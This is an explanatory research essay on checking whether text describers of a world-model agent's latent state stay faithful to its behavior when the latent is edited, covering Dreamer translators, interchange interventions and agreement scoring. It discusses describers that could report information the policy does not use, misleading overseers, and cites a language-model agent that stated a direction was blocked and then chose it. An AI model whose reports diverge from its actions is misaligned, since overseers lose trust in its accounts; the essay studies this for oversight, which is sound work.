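# Do descriptions of a world-model agent's latent state stay consistent with its behavior when the latent is edited?

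## What is tested when a latent state is edited and its description is checked?

A world-model agent is a program that learns a world model, which predicts its environment, and chooses its actions from that model's internal state. Agents of this kind play video games and control simulated robots, often with only images as input. The agent uses each input to update the internal state, called the latent state, which is a long list of numbers summarizing the past and the present.

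People cannot read these numbers, so some researchers train a describer, a second component that turns the latent state into sentences. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) want to know what a robot plans before it moves, for instance which possessions a household robot is about to throw away when told to clean the room. The description helps only if it reports the information that the robot acts on. A simple way to check this is to change the latent state while the agent is running, leave everything else alone, and see whether the description and the behavior change in the same way.

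### From an image to an action

Suppose an agent earns a reward for picking up a key. At the start of a run, the doors to a left and a right room are open, and the camera shows the key in the left room. Then the doors close. Twenty steps later, the agent faces two identical doors, and the image doesn't show where the key is. If the agent still goes to the correct door on nearly every run, its latent state has carried the key's location (unless the agent has drifted towards one door and the image shows that). A recurrent state can carry this information because each step computes it partly from its previous value. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that such a state can retain what no single observation shows.

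The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied the third version to more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Dreamer's latent state has two parts, a recurrent memory *h* and a sampled code *z*. Each time step *t* runs as follows.

The memory updates first, using the old memory, the previous code and the previous action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. This step does not use the current image. Next, an encoder takes the current image $x_t$ and $h_t$ and outputs probabilities, from which the agent draws the code, a list of discrete choices: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The memory and the code make up the latent state, $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$. The policy, a network that the Dreamer papers call the actor, takes the latent state as its only input and outputs probabilities over actions,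 from which the agent draws one: $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The agent does not search through possible futures before it acts.

Information from the glimpse of the key enters through *z* and passes into *h* one step later. After that, *h* has to retain it, because images of closed doors contain no information about the key. Later values of *z* may also hold a trace of it, since the encoder receives *h* along with the image.

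Another component, the dynamics predictor, predicts the code from the memory alone, $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$. Training pulls this prediction and the encoder's code towards each other, while other outputs learn to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the paper on the second version, that this pull encourages the model to reuse information from past steps and so learn long-term dependencies.

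Once the guess is good, the world model can run without camera input. The memory produces a guessed code, the policy picks an action, the memory updates, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout ("imagination" in the Dreamer papers), and the policy learns from these rollouts. In DreamerV3, they start from recorded experience and run for 16 steps, and a critic network estimates the rewards after that.

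In DreamerV2 the world model stays fixed while the policy learns, so the policy's training does not affect the latent state. The latent state is shaped by the need to predict images and rewards, so *h* and *z* may hold the color of the walls and the pattern on the floor whether or not any action ever depends on them. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) similarly observes that Dreamer's world model is trained to retain as much about the environment as possible, which may shorten how far back its memory reaches. That benchmark also resembles the key example, since the agent has to remember where objects are in a maze. Dreamer scored significantly better when its training included an extra loss for predicting the objects' locations. This suggests that the policy uses remembered locations, though a change in training cannot show what the policy used at any particular moment.

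*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three current Dreamer variants that all keep the pair of *h* and *z* but differ in how they tie it to the image. According to *CausalDreamer* (2026), Dreamer 4 instead combines an image tokenizer with a transformer that predicts the dynamics, so an experimenter would have to look for a new place to edit.

### Two readers of one vector

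A describer added to the key agent takes the latent state at each step and produces a sentence such as "the key is in the left room". Barker and Leonetti built a similar describer for DreamerV3, but theirs covers a planned sequence of up to 16 latent states, while the key example needs only the present one. The policy computes $\pi(s)$ and the describer computes $D(s)$ from the same vector $s$, and neither receives the other's output.

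A latent edit replaces $s$ with a changed state $s'$ while the agent runs, leaving all weights untouched. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) writes the edit as an addition, $s' = s + \delta$, made once, after which the model continues on its own. For the key agent, the new values can come from a second run with the key in the right room, stopped at the same step before the closed doors. The experimenter copies the part of that run's latent state that seems to hold the key's room into the first run. This copying is called an interchange intervention, the first run is the base run, and the second is the source run. The test compares the change in description from $D(s)$ to $D(s')$ with the change in behavior from $\pi(s)$ to $\pi(s')$.

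The experimenter has to copy only part of the latent state from the source run. If the experimenter replaces the whole state, the policy and the describer both receive exactly what they would have received in the source run, so both point to the right room. Their agreement then shows only that the describer is accurate in the source run, which could be checked without editing anything.

It is fairly clear that editing *h* can affect a Dreamer agent's behavior. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) took trained DreamerV3 agents and, at each decision, rolled the world model forward from the current state, measured how uncertain the predicted states were, and adjusted *h* by small gradient steps to lower that uncertainty. The encoder then recomputed *z* from the adjusted *h* and the same image, and the actor chose from the adjusted pair. Task performance on 3D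 navigation improved. They wanted to improve the agent and did not include a describer. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also edited DreamerV3, but they fixed the same later actions in advance for the edited and unedited runs, so their results cover the world model's predictions but not what the policy would have chosen. Barker and Leonetti compared the text with what happened when the agent carried out its plan, but made no latent edits. Each study covers part of the test on a DreamerV3 agent, but none combines editing the latent, reading the description and observing the policy's choice.

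### Accurate on ordinary runs, and still unfaithful

The describer's sentence might not report what the policy is using, even if the describer names the correct room on every one of a thousand runs and the agent walks to that room each time.

The glimpse of the key may have left two traces in *h*, with the policy reading one and the describer reading the other. Since the same glimpse produced both traces, they agree on every ordinary run, and you can't tell from ordinary runs that there are two. Or the policy may not use a memory of the key at all. The agent might start drifting towards the left wall as soon as the key appears on the left, then pick the nearer door twenty steps later, while the describer reads an accurate memory of the key that has no effect on the agent's steps. In both cases, the text and the action match because both depend on the scene.

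Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) argue in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* that a decoder, a network that reads information out of another network, shows that information is present (*decodable*) but leaves open whether it affects behavior (*used*). Their test task is close to the key example, though their agent has no world model. The agent has to find a duck with a particular tag and remember which tag was in which of four rooms. They define two grades of faithfulness. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behavior fits the value the decoder reports. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behavior would follow a new value if someone changed the report itself.

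An ordinary describer cannot achieve the second grade because the policy never receives its sentence. Changing "left" to "right" in that sentence therefore has no effect on the agent. A latent edit is made one step earlier, to the vector that both the describer and the policy read, and it tests only whether the two respond alike. A describer can pass that test without its words having any influence on the agent.

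Some studies change the input, which is easier than changing the latent state. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes from the image an object that the driving model's written reasoning had picked out, and measures how the regenerated reasoning and the planned path respond. This can catch text that ignores the evidence, but it can't distinguish two traces from one. If the key starts the run in the other room, both traces change, so the text and the action switch together as they would with a single trace. Editing one trace leaves the key and the image unchanged, so the scene can't explain a change in either output.

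The most recent evidence on how much decodable information an agent uses comes from a language model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a text-based grid with a key and a locked door. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations correctly identified whether the agent held the key in 100% of held-out cases before the model reasoned and in 89.5% afterwards. The first figure is unsurprising because the prompt stated this fact at every step. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway.

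They also edited activations at a location where a readout could predict fairly well how settled the choice of action was. Adding a direction associated with a target action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying in the entire stretch of activations from another decision raised the rate to 20.8%. Okcu and colleagues caution that the agent may still use the information and that only these particular edits failed to control the action. This caution is fair and applies to any edit that has no effect. Still, the readout's high score was a poor guide to which edits would change the agent's action.

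A description can also include the describer's own inferences. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested a world model's memory for blocks that had left the camera's view. A simple probe that read one memory cell at a time found 66% of the hidden blocks, while a much larger probe that read all of the same memory found 89%. The larger probe worked out some positions that the memory did not store in the block's own cell. A describer is usually a large network too, so it might deduce the key's room from scattered hints that the policy does not use.

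*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) first decodes a transformer's beliefs and then tests them by editing, in a small setting. The study found that the transformer's activations encode beliefs about several interacting agents, but called this evidence correlational. It then inserted beliefs from a different input sequence to test whether the transformer's predictions changed to match. The beliefs could be patched one factor at a time. The study measured next-symbol prediction and did not involve a description or a policy.

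### Four possible outcomes

Back at the two closed doors, the key is in the left room and the experimenter has just edited the latent state towards "right".

| Outcome | Description after the edit | Agent's path | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both change | "right room" | right door | The text and the policy draw on the same information |
| Neither changes | "left room" | left door | The edit missed the information or was too weak |
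| Only the text changes | "right room" | left door | The describer reads something that the policy does not use |
| Only the behavior changes | "left room" | right door | The policy uses something that the text does not report |

If the description and the behavior both change to match the edit, the description is now false, because the key has not moved, but it is still faithful to the latent state. Ordinary runs can't separate accuracy from faithfulness, but the edit can. Both outputs have to change in the way the edit intended, because a clumsy edit can damage the latent state so badly that the text becomes nonsense and the agent walks into a wall.

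When an edit changes neither the agent's behavior nor the description, the result provides little evidence about the describer. This is a problem for scoring, because a describer would look perfectly consistent if none of the edits had any effect.

If an edit changes the description but not the agent's behavior, the describer may have failed, or the description may be correct. Suppose the agent's battery is low and the charger is by the left door. An edit moves the key to the right-hand room in the latent state, and the description changes to match, but the agent still goes left to recharge. This case should count against the describer only if the key's location would have affected the agent's action at that moment.

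The last row should worry an overseer most. The description still names the left room, and is still true, but the agent is walking to the right. This describer could have been accurate on every ordinary run. The policy and the describer could diverge like this for several reasons, some of which lie in the edit itself.

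## How are the latent states of world-model agents put into words?

Whether an edit can make the description inconsistent with the behavior depends partly on where the text comes from. Researchers have connected describers to agents in three ways, and we would expect a different result from each for the agent at the two closed doors.

The simplest describer is a separate reader, a network trained to turn the latent states into sentences after the agent has been trained and its weights frozen. (Describers of language-model activations, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, also work on a frozen model.) The agent never receives the sentences. An edit to $s$ changes the input to both the describer $D$ and the policy $\pi$, but this training doesn't make the two networks rely on the same numbers in $s$, so any of the four outcomes can occur.

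A parallel output is text that the agent's own network produces alongside its action. The network computes both from a shared intermediate result, $u = g(s)$, and splits into separate layers near the end. An edit before the split reaches both outputs, while a later edit reaches only one. Sharing layers makes the text and the action more likely to depend on the same features, but doesn't guarantee it, because the last layers can compute the two outputs from different parts of $u$.

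An agent can also produce text, or probabilities for particular answers, and then choose its action from that output alone, $a = \pi(D(s))$. Editing the latent state then can't change the action without changing this output, apart from random variation in the agent's choices. This no longer holds if the policy also reads the latent state directly, $a = \pi(D(s), s)$, because it may learn to ignore the text. The causal self-talk of Roy and colleagues relies on the policy reading the text, since otherwise changing the words could not change the action.

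### What counts as a correct translation

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) was an early paper on the problem of putting agents' vectors into words, though its agents had no world model. In its driving game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection, and they avoid a collision by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers. The agents developed this code during training, so nobody knows what the numbers mean. There are also no pairs of vectors and matching sentences from which an ordinary translation system could learn.

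Their solution was to compare what a listener would believe. Suppose the speaker is in situation $x_a$ and sends the message $z$, while the listener sees $x_b$. A listener who knows how the speaker chooses messages can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible $x_a$ is:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)$$

An English phrase $z'$ also gives rise to a belief of this kind, and Andreas and colleagues estimated it from transcripts of people playing the same game. The quality of a translation is the average difference between the two beliefs:

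$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z' \right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest $q$. Andreas and colleagues suggest that one could treat other networks the same way, with one part as the speaker and another as the listener. For the key agent, the world model would be the speaker, the latent state the message, and the policy the listener. A correct description would then give a person the belief about the key's location that the latent state supports.

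They also considered defining a message's meaning by the action it causes, and they give an example where this conflicts with defining it by the belief it produces. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, while another can only express "few sides" or "many sides". The listener has to pull a lever for large or small shapes. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about the shape, but only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever. They chose the definition based on beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. The conflict arises because the second language is too coarse, and a describer with a small vocabulary can have the same problem.

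Matching beliefs still gives some guarantee about behavior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $q$ is at most $D$, a listener who always picks the best action for its belief loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward by receiving the translation. The proof uses the fact that two close beliefs assign nearly the same expected reward to any given action. With $D = 0.02$ the loss is at most 0.2, but from $D = 0.5$ upwards the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the largest possible loss. A trained policy may not always pick the best action for its belief, since it can ignore part of what the vector contains. The bound also limits only the loss in reward, so the actions themselves may differ.

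In the driving game, a simulated human listener received a translated message and had to guess which of two situations the speaker had been in. It guessed correctly 57% of the time, against 50% with random translations and 45% with a baseline that chose the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations. The figure was 77% with untranslated human messages, so translation lost much of the content. A test of behavior replayed recorded human games and passed the translated messages to a learned agent. The average reward was 1.54, against 1.49 for the baseline and 1.93 for two agents communicating in their own code. Belief matching did better in two simpler games, where players had to identify colors or birds.

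Edited latents are hard to put into words because the formula depends on $p(z \mid x_a)$, which measures how often the speaker sends this vector in each situation. The speaker might never send an edited vector, in which case this term provides very little information. Andreas and colleagues added noise to the messages during training, which smooths these probabilities for small changes. A large edit, or one that combines halves of two runs, could still create a vector unlike any the speaker produces.

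### Translating a Dreamer agent's plan

Barker and Leonetti built the most complete describer for a Dreamer agent. They named it Somniloquy (sleep talking) because they call planning in Dreamer's latent space dreaming. It translates a 16-step rollout into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen as a result. They consider the results necessary because if a robot only says it will wipe the table, people don't know what it will do with the objects on it.

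The translator uses a standard machine translation design. A linear layer converts each pair of *h* and *z* into a fixed-size vector, a transformer encoder processes the sequence, and a transformer decoder generates the words one by one. For the training text, Barker and Leonetti wrote a rule-based narrator for each environment, a program that generates descriptions from the simulator's true state, including the positions of objects. They store these true states with the agent's recorded experience, cut the recordings into short sequences, and train the translator to predict the narrator's words. Neither the world model nor the translator receives the true state as input.

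Training minimizes the usual Dreamer loss plus a weighted translation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{world}} + \beta_{\text{trans}} L_{\text{trans}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{trans}} = 10$$

By default, the translation loss also changes the world model, so training pushes *h* and *z* to encode whatever the narrator mentions. A second version keeps the loss from changing the world model, which makes the translator close to a separate reader, except that it learns while the agent is still learning. Both versions translated about equally well. In one of the two main environments, the default also seemed to give higher and steadier rewards, perhaps because the policy could use the added information. But no term in the loss ties the text to the policy, so the added information could equally form a second trace that only the translator uses.

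The two main environments were Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and a kitchen in the 3D home simulator AI2-THOR, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object. Barker and Leonetti translated a plan into text, executed its actions, and had the narrator describe what happened. They compared the two texts using BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four words. Averaged over five training runs, the scores stayed high in Crafter throughout training but were lower and more variable in AI2-THOR.

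A third environment, built in MiniGrid, had teleporters that moved the agent to a random location, so a single plan could not be expected to match its execution. The researchers therefore sampled 30 plans from each starting state and checked whether the translations mentioned each destination about as often as the agent would land there. The frequencies matched only partly. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining error came from the world model or the translator, and this limitation also applies to the main results. If the text predicts that the agent will collect wood and the agent fails, the latent state may have encoded a mistaken plan that the translator described correctly.

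The study included no latent edits, so it's hard to tell from its scores how the translator would respond to one. In Crafter, every episode of a training run used the same map. A translator that can infer the agent's location may describe the surroundings from the memorized map, so an edit that moves a tree in the latent state might leave the description unchanged. The later states in a plan also contain information about the agent's moves, because each new *h* depends on the previous action. If an edit to the starting state makes the agent move right, the translator can report that move without using the edited information. Checking statements about objects the agent has not reached yet would be a harder test.

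Barker and Leonetti also used the translations as a reward. In a small grid world, they trained a world model on 50,000 random steps, froze it, and trained four policies inside it for goals such as "go to the red key". A policy earned a reward of 1 at the first state where the translation contained the goal phrase. All four reached their goals in every test episode after 100 updates, as did policies trained with the true reward. The text affected the policies only during training, and the finished policies take only the latent state as input.

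In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, a language model that accepts images, to narrate what a robot would do. They replaced its image input with latent states predicted by an already trained DreamerV3 world model. A separate policy uses the robot's observations to propose several plans for a task such as picking up a mug. The world model predicts the result of each plan, and the language model narrates the results and picks a plan that suits the instruction.

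In this setup, the robot's action depends on a separate language model that reads the world model's latent state. The policy that proposes the plans never uses that state, so editing the state can change the robot's behavior only through the language model. If the narration and the chosen plan changed together, that would show how the language model uses its own narration, but not what the original policy relies on.

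### When the describer also receives the action

The same problem with moves is more obvious in DILLO, the describer from *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026). They attached it to robot-arm policies that have no Dreamer-style world model. DILLO takes the policy's latent vector and the next block of planned actions, then writes a short prediction of what will happen and a verdict of Positive or Negative. They call DILLO a "language-action world model" because the describer itself does the predicting.

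DILLO's training text comes from a larger vision-language model, the teacher. Its input is the images from the simulated execution, the exact positions of the gripper and the object, and whether the actions succeeded. DILLO uses a language model with 1 or 4 billion parameters and learns to reproduce the teacher's text from only the latent vector and the actions.

Pappa and colleagues scored the text in two main ways. First, a program extracted directions from it, such as "left" or "approaching the object", and compared them with the movement in the simulator. On three tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the larger DILLO scored 0.586, 0.554 and 0.705 out of 1. This check skips any direction that the text does not mention, so omissions do not lower the score. Second, another language model judged how much of the teacher's description the text supported, with scores between 0.504 and 0.628 on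 the same tasks. For the other benchmark, LIBERO, the paper reports identical figures for the comparison with the simulator and for a comparison with directions in the teacher's text. Therefore, only the MetaWorld figures clearly measure agreement with movement in the simulator.

The DILLO paper concludes that the policy's latent state, combined with the planned actions, contains enough information to predict the outcome, and that it predicts better than the current image. The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because DILLO was trained for the task and received the planned actions, while the baselines that used the current observation had neither advantage. One of these baselines still beat the larger DILLO on a MetaWorld task, scoring 0.687 against 0.554. A sentence like "the gripper moves left" may also come directly from the action input rather than from the latent state.

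In an edit test, DILLO's descriptions could therefore match the policy's behavior even if they don't depend on the latent vector. If an edit makes the policy plan a different movement, DILLO receives the new plan and can describe it correctly from that alone. An experimenter would have to keep the action input fixed to find out whether the edited latent itself affected the text.

The training data may also teach the describer to correct a mistaken latent state wherever it recognizes one. Pappa and colleagues added noise to some of the policy's observations so that it would misread the scene and fail, while the teacher still described the true outcome. Training on such examples is useful for predicting failures, but after an edit, the describer should report the mistake rather than correct it.

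DILLO can also influence behavior. The policy proposes five blocks of actions, and the robot executes one with a Positive verdict, if any. On a soccer task, this raised the number of successes from 13 to 16 out of 20 episodes. The verdict comes after the description in the generated text, so it may depend on the description. But the verdict can only select among actions that the policy has already proposed from its own latent state.

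### Text beside the action and before it

*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single vision-language model to generate both a short statement of the next step and tokens that encode a movement of the robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction. It was trained on recordings of an arm pushing blocks around a table, with almost 400,000 captions.

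The order of the two outputs affects what an edit could do, because the network generates one token at a time and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. If the statement comes first, the movement can depend on its words, although the network can also take the movement directly from the image. If the movement comes first, the network can generate a statement that fits it. Wulff and colleagues tried both orders and found that movements were slightly more accurate when generated before the statement.

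The paper scored the statements against the dataset's captions, using BLEU and a similar measure of shared words, and the movements against those of the recorded expert. Neither score compares a statement with the movement the model generated alongside it. The movements also matched the expert's poorly. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 with the statement first and 0.04 with the movement first, and reached only 0.16 with additional pretraining. The paper acknowledges that a description is not guaranteed to fit the executed trajectory.

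Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, choose actions by means of answers. Their model takes the current image, a proposed sequence of actions and a yes/no question about the future, such as whether the gripper will be touching a block. Each task comes with a set of questions $Q_i$, desired answers $A_i^*$ and weights $W_i$. The value of an action sequence $a$ from the current state $S$ is

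$$V(S, a) = \sum_i W_i \, p(A_i^* \mid S, a, Q_i)$$

and a planner searches for the actions with the highest value. For harder tasks, it starts from a sequence that another policy proposes and improves it step by step.

The answers matched the simulator's true state about 93% of the time in one simulated environment and 97% in the other. Accuracy fell to about 88% with unfamiliar blocks or backgrounds. Berg and colleagues measured behavior separately. Average success rose from 14.4% with the starting policy to 81.6% with planning in the first environment, and from 45.3% to 76.0% in the second.

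The model works from the current image and carries no memory from one step to the next, so an experimenter would have to edit its internal activations. If an edit makes the model answer "yes" to the question about the gripper for some sequence of actions, the value of that sequence rises and the planner becomes more likely to choose it. This design links the answer to the behavior even when the answer is wrong, but only for questions that belong to the task. If someone also asks the model where the key is, the planner doesn't use the answer, so the answer can diverge from the behavior as any parallel output can.

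### Why matching a caption is not enough

Some of these scores are poor at detecting the kind of change that an edit should produce. If the reference caption is "the key is in the left room", a description that replaces "left" with "right" still gets a BLEU-4 score of about 0.64, because most of the short word sequences match. A correct paraphrase, "the left room holds the key", scores 0 without smoothing because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Wulff and colleagues ran into this problem with paraphrases when their model wrote "move" where the caption had "place". The problem matters less for Barker and Leonetti, whose translator learned the narrator's fixed phrasing, but a single wrong word in a long narration would lower the score very little.

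The main problem is that no score computed from runs with an unedited latent can separate a describer that reads the policy's own trace of the key from one that reads a separate trace. Both write the same sentence on every such run, so even a better measure of text would rate them equally, whether it relied on captions, human judges or the simulator.

After an edit, the caption can favor the wrong describer. The narrator reads the true state of the world, where the key is still in the left room, so a description that has not changed scores higher. Barker and Leonetti's comparison with the executed plan accounts for the agent's new path, but it can still penalize a faithful description of where the agent expects the key to be. A faithful translation of the edited plan might be "I will go through the right door and pick up the key". The agent goes through the right door and finds no key, so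 the translation loses points for an error that the experimenter put into the latent state.

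## How does an interchange test compare the description with the behavior?

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter can compare the description with the source run instead of with the key's true position. Researchers developed the method for networks with a single output, such as the answer to a question. An agent with a describer has two outputs, the description and the behavior, and the test has to score them together.

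### Copying part of one run into another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at a location $L_1$, and then adds the third. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the values at $L_1$ with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If $L_1$ holds only the first number, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

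The hypothesis about the network is a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The experimenter makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network, then compares the two outputs. If they match for every pair of inputs, $L_1$ plays the role of the sum in the causal model.

The inserted values have to come from a real run. In the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a network's internal values correspond to values in the causal model only if some input produces them. For the key agent, values from a run with the key in the right-hand room stand for "right". A vector the experimenter made up might not stand for anything, and then we couldn't tell what the text or the action should be.

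The swapped part doesn't have to be a set of individual numbers in the vector. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, rotate the vector into new coordinates, swap some of these, and rotate back. With one source run, this amounts to

$$s' = s_{\text{base}} + P\,(s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ is a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in the edit target and removes the rest. If $P$ keeps everything, the formula gives the whole source state, and if it keeps nothing, the base state stays as it was.

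For example, take a state with just two numbers, (2, 5) in the base run and (−1, 7) in the source run, and suppose the agent stores the key's room in their sum. The projector onto that direction is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The source state minus the base state is (−3, 2), which $P$ maps to (−0.5, −0.5), so the edited state is (1.5, 4.5). Its two numbers sum to 6, as in the source run, and still differ by 3, as in the base run. The edit changes both numbers but transfers only their sum from the source run.

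In Dreamer, the formula suits the memory $h$ better than the code $z$, because $h$ is a list of continuous numbers while $z$ is made up of discrete choices. A point partway between two of those choices is a code the agent never samples, so an experimenter would probably have to edit $z$ by replacing whole choices.

### Scoring the swaps

Trained networks rarely match a causal model on every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output:

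$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i = y_i^{*}\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the network's output after swap $i$ and $y_i^{*}$ is the causal model's. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the experimenter swaps each run only with itself, nothing changes and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

A high score can therefore come from swaps that don't change the causal model's prediction. If the key is in the left room in both the base and the source run, the causal model predicts the left door with or without the swap. An edit that does nothing counts as correct on such a pair, and if half the pairs are like this, it scores about 50% overall. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked separately at what they call impactful pairs, where the swap changes the causal model's output. For the key agent, this means using only pairs of runs in which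 the key is in different rooms.

Even then, a score well above 50% may be weak evidence that a causal model is accurate. Wu and colleagues had Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, answer yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise. One causal model contained a yes/no variable for whether the price was above the lower bound. The researchers trained a search to find the part of Alpaca's activations that best acted as this variable, and accuracy reached 90%. But two other causal models, which they consider inaccurate accounts of Alpaca, still reached 70% and 72%.

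Replacing the learned rotation with a random one shows how much of the score doesn't depend on learning it. At one location, an accurate causal model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.53, while the two inaccurate models still scored about 0.60. The same search on a network with random weights, which could not do the task at all, reached up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). That accuracy dropped to 0% when the prompts were varied. The key agent's score must therefore be measured on runs that were not used to search for the edit target, and compared with a baseline from edits that should not carry the key's location.

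### One edit with two outputs

A causal model of the key agent needs an output for the text and another for the door. Let $K$ be the key's room according to the latent state. The text should always name $K$. The agent should go through the door to $K$ if its battery is full, and through the door next to the charger if its battery is low:

$$T^{*} = K, \qquad A^{*} = \begin{cases} K & \text{if the battery is full} \\ \text{the charger's side} & \text{if the battery is low} \end{cases}$$

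The experimenter edits the base run once and gives the same edited state $s'$ to the describer and the policy. The experimenter can then immediately compare the text $D(s')$ with $T^{*}$ and read the action probabilities $\pi(s')$. But if the agent is still some distance from the doors, its next step may be the same for both. The experimenter can instead let the agent continue until it reaches a door, but the edit may fade on the way.

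A swap from "left" to "right" should change both the text and the behavior when the battery is full, but only the text when the battery is low and the charger is on the left. The agreement rate is the share of swaps after which either both outputs or neither follow the source run, so the second case counts as a mismatch even though the causal model predicts it. The rate therefore makes sense only for swaps where the causal model predicts that both outputs change. For the rest, the experimenter can count how often both outputs match the causal model.

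Swaps with a low battery are still useful, because full-battery swaps alone can't distinguish a description of the key from a description of the agent's next move. Suppose a describer has learned to detect which door the agent is about to take and always places the key behind it. This describer matches the behavior perfectly when the battery is full, but when the battery is low and the agent heads for the charger, it names the charger's room and misses the edit.

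If an edit only damages the latent state, neither the description nor the behavior follows the source run, so the case counts as a match in the agreement rate. An experimenter should record whether each output followed the base run, the source run or neither.

### What separate success rates leave open

Imagine 100 swaps in which the battery is full and the key's room differs between the two runs. The text follows the source run 80 times and the action follows it 70 times. (All the counts in this example are made up.)

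These two totals only loosely constrain how often the text and the action follow on the same swaps. Both could follow on as many as 70 swaps, if the text follows whenever the action does, or as few as 50, if the text's 20 failures and the action's 30 failures all fall on different swaps. If both follow on $j$ swaps, then neither follows on $j - 50$, and the agreement rate is $2j - 50$ percent, which can range from 50% to 90%.

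The table compares two describers attached to the same agent, with the same 100 swaps. The last row gives the average result if the text and the action were statistically independent, in which case both would follow the swap in $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 56$ cases.

| | Both follow | Text only | Action only | Neither | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First describer | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 86% |
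| Second describer | 52 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 54% |
| Independent outputs | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 62% |

The first describer agrees with the behavior far more often than independent outputs would, and the second slightly less often. Someone who scored the text and the action separately would miss this difference and rate the two describers as equally good. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 at the level expected from independent outputs and 1 at perfect agreement. It is $(86 - 62)/(100 - 62) = 0.63$ for the first describer and −0.21 for the second.

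Swaps that changed the agent's action but not the description matter most to an overseer. The first describer missed 2 of the 70 changes in action (3%), and the second missed 18 (26%). In the other 30 swaps, where the action did not change, the first describer's text still changed 12 times and the second's 28 times.

The 18 swaps on which neither the text nor the action followed the edit raise the first describer's agreement rate, although they may only mean that some edits were too weak. Excluding such swaps, the first describer's text and action agree on 68 of 82 swaps (83%), and the second's agree on 52 of 98 (53%). The exclusion doesn't change the conclusion here, but it might in an experiment with mostly weak edits, so the full table is more useful than any single rate.

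Strong agreement can also come from an edit that covers too much. Suppose the policy reads one trace of the key, the describer reads another, and the edit target contains both. A strong edit would change both traces and a weak one would change neither, so the outputs would agree on every swap despite relying on different traces. Editing only one trace would reveal the difference.

### Deciding what the text claims

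The counts depend on someone being able to tell whether a description follows the source run. This is easy for "the key is in the right room" but harder for "I will get the key and leave through the far side". Similarity scores such as BLEU are a poor way to judge this, because a successful description and a failed one can differ by a single word.

It's better to write down fixed questions before making any edits. For the key agent, the main question is "Where does this text place the key?", and the possible answers are "left", "right", and "unclear or not mentioned". A second question should be about something the edit isn't supposed to change, such as the battery level. If that answer also changes, the edit has probably disturbed more than the key's location.

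The experimenter can ask the questions of a person or a language model that has read the finished description. Asking the describer directly, if it accepts questions, is a different test, because it might answer "right" when asked about the key and still leave the key out of its ordinary descriptions. That omission is a miss for an overseer who reads only the ordinary descriptions.

The judge should not know which edit the experimenter made or which door the agent took. A judge who knows that the agent went right could easily read "the key is through the door ahead" as meaning the right room, which would inflate the agreement rate. Mixing in descriptions of unedited runs makes it harder for the judge to guess what happened. If the experimenter labels those descriptions by hand, they can also use them to estimate how often the judge makes mistakes.

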